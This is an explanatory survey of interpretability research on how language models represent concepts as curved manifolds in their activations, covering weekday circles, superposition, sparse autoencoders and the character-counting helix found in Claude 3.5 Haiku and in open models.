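# Unsupervised manifold discovery in model activations, and whether it can be automated at scale

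## The terms and tools needed to look inside a model

Unsupervised manifold discovery is the search for curved shapes in a neural network's internal activity without specifying in advance which concept to look for. A standard example is a circle in a language model's activity on which the days of the week lie in calendar order. The search belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Researchers found most of the known shapes by guessing that a model would represent a particular concept, such as dates or colours, in an orderly way, and then checking with labelled examples. The main reason to search without labels is that a model may also contain shapes that nobody would think to guess.

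### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activation. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studies Llama-2 models whose activations range from 4,096 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. When researchers describe directions, planes and circles "inside a model", they are describing where these points fall when many different texts pass through it. In image models, patches of the picture take the place of tokens.

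Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer layer adds to the activation it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output)

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that transforms each token's activation separately. The running total is the residual stream: at layer 20 it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers of attention and MLP parts have added. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can add a vector of their own partway through and let the remaining layers carry on from there.

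Looking for concepts in single neurons mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. There is no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to work better, since no operation there favours the coordinate axes over any other direction.

### Concepts as directions

The usual alternative is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present, each scaled by its strength:

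h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The φs are fixed directions and the αs are numbers that depend on the input x. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an input that has a lot to do with fur would lie far along a "furriness" direction. The best-known evidence for such directions is older and comes from word vectors, where the step from "women" to "men" roughly equals the step from "queen" to "king".

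In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are linear, from a weak version, that some are. They point to work showing that the strong version is false for some models. The weak version has considerable support, since several of the tools below rely on it and work. "Linear" is ambiguous, however. A circle is compatible with linearity in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane whose contribution can still add to everything else in the sum. But it contradicts a further assumption, common in early statements of the hypothesis, that each concept takes up only one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out to refute that assumption in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

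A model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. The superposition hypothesis says that it does this by using nearly perpendicular directions, which works because only a few concepts are active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features, or properties of the input that the network represents, can be stored this way. Suppose there are m features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of which are active at once, and each has a unit-length direction. The directions are chosen so that the inner product of any two is smaller than ε/k in absolute value. The inner product of the activation with one feature's direction then gives that feature's value plus interference from at most k others. Each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error stays below ε. Suitable directions exist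 once the number of dimensions d is of the order of k² log m, so the number of features can grow exponentially with d.

They also proved that no scheme with this kind of linear readout can do much better, whereas a nonlinear readout needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. So a model could store features linearly in a space too small for a linear readout to recover them all. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

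### Probes, principal components and interventions

A linear probe is a model, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names from around the world through Llama-2, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

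The usual score for such a prediction is R², or variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The same score can be used to evaluate a reconstruction of the activations, where it is the share of their variance that the reconstruction recovers. On names outside the training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.911 for places worldwide and 0.359 for places in New York City.

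These figures are easy to overinterpret. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a latitude probe would also do well on a model that had only a separate "is in country X" direction for each country, because the training labels would supply the map. When they withheld whole countries from training, the probe got the relative positions of the missing places about right but their absolute positions wrong, which they took as weak evidence for a real map. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) measured how well the spelling of place names predicts location without a language model. Counts of short letter sequences alone reached an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.33 for New York City. The world probe scores well above this baseline, but the New York probe's 0.359 is within the margin of error of it.

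Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) applied PCA to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The first component followed the clock time, and the second and third together contained the ring of weekdays. PCA is fast and makes good pictures, but it cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, and it forces them to be perpendicular, so if superposition is real, PCA cannot separate all the concepts.

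Probes and PCA show what an activation contains, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on activations while the model runs. Steering means changing an activation to see how the output changes. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a common way to steer a model towards truthfulness, which is to average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and add the difference to the model's activations. Ablation means removing part of an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. Engels and colleagues set everything except a circle representing the days of the week to its average value, to test whether the model could answer a question about dates from the circle alone.

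### Sparse autoencoders

The most widely used tool for pulling activations apart without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each direction in the dictionary is an atom. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of coefficients z, one per atom and almost all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each atom by its coefficient and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms. In the standard version, training minimises

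‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it penalises the autoencoder for using many atoms; the constant λ sets how heavily. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be more direct, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the coefficients of atoms that ought to be fully on. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients for each activation.

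A person or a language model then labels each atom by looking at the text that activates it. Goodfire's examples include one atom for words beginning with "Hor" and another for words related to absorption. The reconstructions are imperfect, sometimes badly. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million atoms inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

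An atom is one-dimensional by construction. It is a fixed vector, and only its coefficient changes from one input to the next. In the standard design the coefficient is never negative, so an atom can represent only points on a ray from the origin. A position in a plane takes two numbers, so a weekday circle needs several atoms, and training that favors using few atoms at a time tends to split the circle among many.

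### Choosing the concept before or after the search

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to look for concepts in a network. In a supervised search, the researcher picks a concept, labels inputs for it, and looks for the part of the activation that matches. Probing is the standard example. In an unsupervised search, the researcher first decomposes the activations, with a method such as PCA or a sparse autoencoder, and then interprets each part. Supervised search often works better when good labels are available, and Barez and colleagues report that it frequently beats sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and at steering. But it needs new labels for every concept, and it can only find concepts that researchers already have in mind, which are not always the right ones. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a Fourier transform, which researchers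 understood only in retrospect.

When a model represents a concept as a shape, a supervised probe can perform well without revealing the shape. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, and a researcher trains a separate probe to detect each day. All seven probes work, because a straight line can separate any one of the points from the other six. The researcher now has seven directions but hasn't learned that the days form a circle. Suppose the researcher instead numbers the days from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday) and trains a linear probe to predict the number. If the days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the best linear readout from the circle's two coordinates has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday is right beside Monday. That score would look like a fairly good linear representation of "day number". To find the circle, the researcher would have to train the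 probe to predict cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7) for day α, and would only choose those targets if they already suspected a cycle of seven.

Engels and colleagues used that target in some of their experiments, but they first found the circle with an unsupervised method. They grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. An automatic score later ranked the GPT-2 weekday group ninth out of 1,000, though they had already picked it out by eye.

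They then tested whether models use such a circle, on prompts like "Two days from Monday is". When they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and averaged out the rest, the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed almost as much as when they swapped the entire activation, at least in the early layers. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the plane from the unsupervised search was slightly less effective than one fitted with labels (an average score of −2.01 against −2.58, where lower means a stronger shift to the new day's answer). When they reused both planes unchanged at layer 6, the unsupervised one still scored −2.32, while the labelled one had no effect, with a score of 0.029. Even with the unsupervised plane, they used labels to place the days within it.

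The shape matters for control too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. When the activations moved along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the circle, the model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they moved along a curve fitted through the seven days, the answer passed through the days in order.

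Gupta and colleagues have since questioned whether the model uses the positions between weekdays. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Naming a clock time shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. The states still follow calendar order, and the response was smoother at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. But a smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points, so the curve alone is not evidence that the model uses the positions between them.

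The days of the week are a familiar cycle, so somebody would probably have looked for this circle eventually. Goodfire reports that its unsupervised pipeline found a less predictable shape in a language model. Words lie along it according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. The company expects research agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments, to collect findings like this at scale. It is still an open question whether researchers can find, test and explain the shapes a model uses without someone guessing them first, and whether machines can do that work.

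## What it means for a concept to form a manifold

Whether the weekdays form a circle or only seven separate states depends partly on the definition of a manifold. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks flat from close up. A short piece of a curve resembles a line segment, and a small patch of a sphere resembles a piece of a plane. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks by treating a concept as a space of possible values, such as an interval for historical time or a circle for hue. A map φ sends each value z to a distinct point φ(z) in activation space. If φ is continuous, meaning that it sends nearby values to nearby points, the set of these points is the concept's feature manifold. Under mild conditions, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and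 a rectangle becomes a sheet, however much they bend.

An activation usually represents several concepts at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe it as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ f_i(m_i)

The sum runs over the few manifolds that are active on the input, m_i is a position on manifold i, and f_i maps that position to a point in activation space. For "a warm Tuesday in 1987", the active manifolds might be temperature, weekday and year, and the activation would be the sum of one point from each. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray from the origin, because a point on a ray is a fixed direction times a non-negative number. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a setting for proofs and do not claim that real networks obey it.

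A concept can also be present more or less strongly, whatever its value. Engels and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2, where the leading component of each calendar group tracked intensity, so the whole set looked more like a cone than a circle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) writes each term as a strength times a vector of length 1, so that only the vector's direction encodes the value.

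### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

Take the circle p(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). One number, the angle θ, is enough to name a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is one. The smallest flat space that contains it is a plane, so its embedding dimension is two. Now add a ripple:

q(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, 0.3 cos 3θ)

This loop rises and falls three times on its way round. The angle still specifies every point, but no plane contains the loop, so the embedding dimension is three. The ripple is easy to miss because, with evenly spaced points, the first two coordinates each have a variance of 0.5 and the third has only 0.045. A plot of the top two principal components therefore shows a perfect circle and captures 96% of the variance. When Modell and colleagues plotted a third component for the published weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B, they found that those loops also rose and fell.

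The embedding dimension determines how much of the activation space a concept takes up. In the additive mixture, superposition begins when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation. Curving a manifold into more dimensions therefore leaves fewer for other concepts, and there are two good explanations of how the curvature benefits the model.

The number of dimensions a manifold occupies affects what later layers can read from it. A weighted sum of the coordinates of a plain circle is always a smooth wave with one peak per turn. Each extra coordinate adds another function of the concept that a weighted sum can pick out. Modell proves that, under the additive model, the shape of a manifold carries the same information as the functions that can be read from it linearly. In Llama 2 7B, the manifold for the release dates of songs, films and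 books has enough dimensions to separate, at least approximately, each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

The other explanation is that a curve can give better resolution than a single ray. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text, and considers a model that has to tell 150 positions apart. If the positions lie along a single ray, either the last one is very far from the origin or neighbouring ones are too close together to distinguish reliably when there is noise. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the points well apart and at a similar distance from the origin.

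### Telling one feature from two

Plotting any two unrelated features against each other gives a two-dimensional cloud, so Engels and colleagues ask whether a multidimensional feature is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or form a mixture.

Two coordinates a and b are independent when p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Suppose a feature takes four equally likely values, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its coordinates are dependent, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0, and their mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is 1 bit. But rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to (±0.71, ±0.71), where the two signs vary independently. The mutual information is now zero, and the feature is two separate yes-or-no features. The separability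 index of Engels and colleagues therefore takes the minimum mutual information over all rotations. Seven equally likely points evenly spaced around a circle never fall below about 1.95 bits, so they pass this test, but four seasons evenly spaced around a circle would fail it, even though the seasons form a cycle.

A mixture is a cloud of points made of pieces that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. Engels and colleagues give the example of dog breeds, each with its own direction. Their mixture index is the largest fraction of cases in which a single projection of the feature is close to zero, meaning within a tenth of the projection's typical size. With seven equally common breeds, the projection onto the first breed's direction is zero for the other six, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. With seven weekdays around a circle, no projection can be close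 to zero for more than two days, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29. A feature counts as irreducible if its mixture index is low and its separability index is high.

A feature can form a manifold and still be reducible. A flat map is a two-dimensional manifold, but it is reducible if latitude and longitude vary independently, and Engels and colleagues use it as their example of a separable feature. Both reducibility scores also depend on which inputs the researcher samples. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical, with no intervention on the model, and that in practice they give a somewhat subjective degree of reducibility.

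### Distance along the manifold

Continuity requires nearby values to have nearby points, but it doesn't fix how near. Modell and colleagues treat a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance d between any two of them. For hue, the distance could be the angle around the colour wheel. They then assume that for values close together, the cosine similarity of the two representations depends only on this distance, and falls as the distance grows:

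cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c lie √(2 − 2c) apart. For small d, g(d²) is roughly 1 + g′(0)d², so the two points lie about √(−2g′(0)) × d apart. The multiplier is the same everywhere on the manifold. Adding up many small steps gives their main theorem:

length of a path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the same path in the concept

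On a plain circle, cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2, so g′(0) = −1/2 and the multiplier is 1. The length of the shortest path along the manifold measures how different two values are, even for distant points, whose cosine similarity may be uninformative.

They tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 and on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The years lay along a curve in almost exactly the right order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were too far apart for distances along the curve to match differences in years. When the researchers replaced each year by log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between distances along the curve and differences on the new scale rose to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. The fit was also good for dates (0.97) but weaker for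 colours.

The result for years is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithm after the simpler scale had failed. With enough freedom in choosing the distance, one can fit almost any ordered curve. They say that guessing a metric by hand does not scale and would be difficult for a concept like emotion.

### Where circles and curves come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace many of these shapes to how often words appear near each other. How often two months occur together in text depends mostly on the number of months between them. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, suitably normalised, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading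 eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, so the coordinates of month i are, up to a constant,

(a₁ cos k₁x_i, a₁ sin k₁x_i, a₂ cos k₂x_i, a₂ sin k₂x_i, …)

where x_i is the month's place in the year, on a scale from −1 to 1. The slowest pair of waves draws the circle, and the faster pairs are the ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially over a range σ, then k_n = πn and a_n approaches √(2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²)) as the number of evenly spaced words grows. For σ = 1, which is half a year, the second pair of waves is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. Historical years do not wrap around, and for them the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model.

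The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from the Wikipedia table and still recovered the months in order (excluding "May", which is also a verb). Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", vary with the season, and they are enough to place the months. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the agreement with language models is an empirical finding.

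A circle that comes from correlations may still have no function. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With 1,000 dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the months in a circle because overlap between the directions for related words helps reconstruct them, since "December" is evidence for "Christmas". With more dimensions, the months had nearly perpendicular directions and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order up to a higher number of dimensions than the months did.

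Prieto and colleagues contrast this with networks that need a coordinate for their task. They trained one to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities, showing it each pair only once so that the inputs had no correlations to exploit. The network still formed a map in its embeddings. Its accuracy was 93% when the embeddings kept only the map's coordinates, and 22% when those coordinates were removed. They reserve the term "feature manifold" for shapes like this and call the month circle "feature geometry". The distinction is useful but harder to apply to a large language model, where a circle could arise from correlations and later layers could still learn to calculate with it.

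Some shapes form within a single prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the language model and the process. Thirty of the 40 processes were new, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

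### Hard cases

The weekdays are a hard case because any seven distinct points satisfy the continuous-map definition when the concept has only seven values. Calling them a circle makes a further claim about the distances between the points or what lies in the gaps. Engels and colleagues found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday", and at layer 30 the points shifted towards Monday and Wednesday respectively. This suggests a continuum, although irrelevant phrases also shifted the days in Gupta and colleagues' experiments. The irreducibility scores can't be used to test for a continuum, since the heptagon passes without one. There is good evidence for the cyclic order but not for a continuum between the days.

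Ripples raise a different worry, which is that a shape may reflect lack of room and nothing about the concept. In a toy model by Gurnee and colleagues, 150 unit vectors stand for points around a circle. Each is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. They then keep only the five leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which amount to a constant and two pairs of waves. If these have equal weight, the similarity of two points an angle Δ apart becomes

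(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The cosine similarity between two points on the circle starts at 1, reaches 0 when they are 72 degrees apart, drops to −0.25 near 105 degrees and climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side. Nobody built these rises and falls into the data. In three dimensions the curve ripples, and when the researchers simulated points on an ordinary sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all other points, the points settled into the shape of a baseball's seam. The curves for colours, dates and years in Modell and colleagues' plots look much the same. So we should expect ripples when a finely graded quantity is represented in a small space, and they are poor evidence of extra structure in the concept. They also show why the assumption about cosine similarity can hold only locally.

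Hierarchies fit the manifold description less well. A tree of animal species has a natural distance, the number of steps between two branches, so Modell and colleagues can include it as a metric space. But a continuous tree is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of a branching point looks like a line. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry argument does not cover hierarchies. Hierarchies may not need curved geometry. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive from the linear representation hypothesis that large enough sparse autoencoders should recover both general and specific concepts. They tested three hierarchies, including geography and species, in two text-embedding models. Recovery at every level was best in the two largest autoencoders, which had about 65,000 and 131,000 atoms.

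Lastly, a shape may exist only in averages. Researchers often average the activations for each value of a concept and plot the averages. If half of all "Tuesday" activations sat with Monday's and half with Wednesday's, their average would fall between the two, where no activation lies. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used averages to study four ordered quantities in three models, and they warn that a clean line of averages is necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to lie near a line. They count the nesting depth of brackets as a one-dimensional manifold because a single component explained over 90% of the variance among the averages in the middle and later layers. Yet in Gemma-2-2B at layer 8, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and depth 0 stood apart, and two clusters would produce the same score. They found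 no coherent manifold for the order of magnitude of numbers, although a linear probe could predict this quantity on unseen examples with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69.

Whether a concept forms a manifold can also depend on the layer. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) found a colour wheel and an arc of musical pitches that were clearest in intermediate layers and faded in later ones, so a claim that a model has a colour circle should specify the layer.

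### Convention and hope

Bhalla and colleagues admit in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They adopt the strict definition as a working assumption but leave open whether real representations satisfy it, and there is some evidence that they don't. According to *Manifold Bandits* (2026), Robinson and colleagues found that token embeddings contain singular points and that their local dimension varies from place to place. Later work describes the representations as smooth pieces joined together. These findings concern a model's token embeddings taken together, so a single concept such as hue could still form a smooth manifold.

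If the strict definition failed for single concepts too, activations could still be sums of points from a few low-dimensional sets. Each set would still have an embedding dimension, and the irreducibility tests would still apply, since none of this requires smoothness. A method that searches for small subspaces could still find the weekdays. But each concept would lose its single intrinsic dimension, a well-defined direction of travel at every point, and in some cases the paths between its points. Modell and colleagues' theorem is about the lengths of paths, so it would not apply to seven isolated points.

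## What a hand-built target supplies

A supervised search for a manifold starts from a target that a researcher builds by hand: a variable, such as the year, and inputs labelled with its values. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a variable that the model probably tracks.
2. Write or collect inputs in which the variable takes many values while the rest of the text varies.
3. Save the activations at one layer and average those that share a value, which leaves one mean vector per value.
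4. Apply PCA to the mean vectors, or train probes, to find a small subspace that contains them.
5. Change the activation inside that subspace while the model runs, and check that the output changes as predicted.

The most detailed example is the study of line breaks in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Gurnee and colleagues.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much of the text that language models train on, such as emails, source code and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to infer the width, count the characters so far in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. The input doesn't state the width or the character count, and tokens aren't labeled with their lengths.

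Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed every line break, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. A short program can label every token in this text with the number of characters since the last break. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability for every k.

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but a model that stores the count along a curve can score as well as one that stores it along a straight line. Suppose the counts were evenly spaced along a semicircle, from θ = −90° to θ = 90°. The best linear readout would be a multiple of sin θ, and its R² would be 96/π⁴, or 0.986. R² measures only how well one direction predicts the count, not whether the points also move in other directions.

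To see those other directions, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the means. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The means trace something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six.

The researchers also had a dictionary of 10 million atoms, trained on the model without labels. They calculated each atom's average coefficient at each count and found ten atoms whose averages rise and fall smoothly, each over its own range of counts. When they rebuilt the activations from these ten atoms alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms' directions.

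To test whether the model uses the curve, they first set the activation's leading components in this subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but not otherwise. Then they changed the count itself. In their test prompt, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. They swapped the mean vector for 42 with the mean vector for another count c:

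a_patched = a_original − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at three neighbouring early layers, and changed the count at the preceding token to match. Swapping only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is better evidence than the ablation, because the result depends on where each count lies in the subspace. Since counts are whole numbers, there is no question about what lies between the points, unlike with the weekdays.

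Knowing the shape made the rest of the calculation easier to follow. The line width has its own curve, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, compare a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier one. Certain heads rotate the two curves so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i, and the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. A one-dimensional code would not allow this, because the comparison would multiply the two numbers, and their product does not peak where they agree.

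Several heads do this with different offsets, and their outputs add up to an estimate of the characters remaining. Later in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text the boundary had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

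The researchers also used their account to find a way to disrupt the model's line-break prediction. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the test prompt disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect mostly came from code or were delimiters.

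### Finding the right variables

Gurnee and colleagues at first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress. Some of their early probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They had not thought to distinguish line width from character count, did not expect the model to represent line width only at line-break tokens, and used one-dimensional regression probes, which could not reveal a curve.

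They overcame this with the unsupervised dictionary. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which atoms excite or inhibit which others on a particular prompt, and it contained separate atoms for the width of the previous line, the position in the current line and the distance from the limit. But the dictionary was not enough on its own either, because dozens of atoms seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not reveal how they differed. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the atoms on their synthetic text, where the count was known at every token.

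The labels in this study took almost no effort to make, and the hard part was knowing which ones to make. The researchers say that even with the right variables, the geometric approach is "expensive in researcher time". They consider it straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrise (describe with a few numbers). A character count is about as easy as a target can be, whereas no short program computes how sarcastic a sentence is, and it isn't obvious how many numbers sarcasm would take. The researchers describe their result as an "existence proof more than a general recipe" and call for unsupervised methods that could detect such manifolds.

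### The same curve in open models

Once the variable was known, other researchers could repeat the procedure on open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five model families, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. These are some of the results:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | Probe R² | Variance of the means in three components |
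|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth, ordered curve like Haiku's, though it fits into fewer dimensions and is clearest in somewhat later layers. A good representation of the count does not guarantee good line breaks. The smaller Pythia model has a slightly higher probe score than the larger one, but it places only slightly more than half as many line breaks correctly.

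In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found that the means lay on a helix, at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with three components holding 96.8% of their variance. They then removed those components, which sharply increased the model's error in placing line breaks. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace did not.

Both groups fitted their probes only on text wrapped at 150 characters, which weakens the comparison with Haiku. At a single width, a token with 100 characters before it on the line always has 50 after it, so a probe for the character count can't be told apart from a probe for the number of characters remaining. The Haiku study used 28 widths, which makes it possible to separate the two. The choice of width may also have affected the shape. In the stronger models for which T-Tech fitted a period, the helix makes one turn in about 155 characters,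 close to the length of a line.

Todd and colleagues then used the helix as a training target. They fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, with no penalty for wrong line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the line breaks. But when they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix. They note that using this technique more widely would require methods that discover suitable target shapes automatically.

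A similar mechanism appears in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words and found three attention heads whose output grows as the end approaches. On prompts with random strings of equal length, the target length and the current position lie on two curves, which line up where the position equals the target, as they do in Haiku. Two of the three authors had also worked on the Haiku study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The team then searched unlabelled text for places where these heads were active, and found them tracking the ends of tweets quoted in news articles and the layout of text tables. A labelled study can therefore start an unlabelled search, but only for further uses of a mechanism researchers already understand.

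Bassi and Tomar applied the procedure to bracket depth, indentation, table position and the magnitude of numbers, with mixed results. In one test, they took the three leading directions of the mean vectors and swapped that part of the activation between tokens with different labels. For every quantity and model, this reduced a probe's accuracy more than 28 times as much as swapping random directions. This held even for the magnitude of numbers, for which they had found no coherent manifold. The test therefore shows that information about the label is concentrated in a few directions, but not what shape the points make there. They also measured only the probe's accuracy and did not check whether the model's own output changed.

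### What averaging removes

Averaging the activations for each value lets a labelled study get around superposition without separating the other concepts. Modell writes an activation as x = φ(z) + η(ξ), where z is the value of the chosen concept and ξ is everything else about the input. If ξ is independent of z, then averaging over all inputs with the same z gives

E[x | z] = φ(z) + E[η(ξ)]

The last term does not depend on z, so it shifts the whole curve without changing its shape. The topic, the grammar and the particular word may account for most of a single activation, but over enough tokens their contributions average to this constant.

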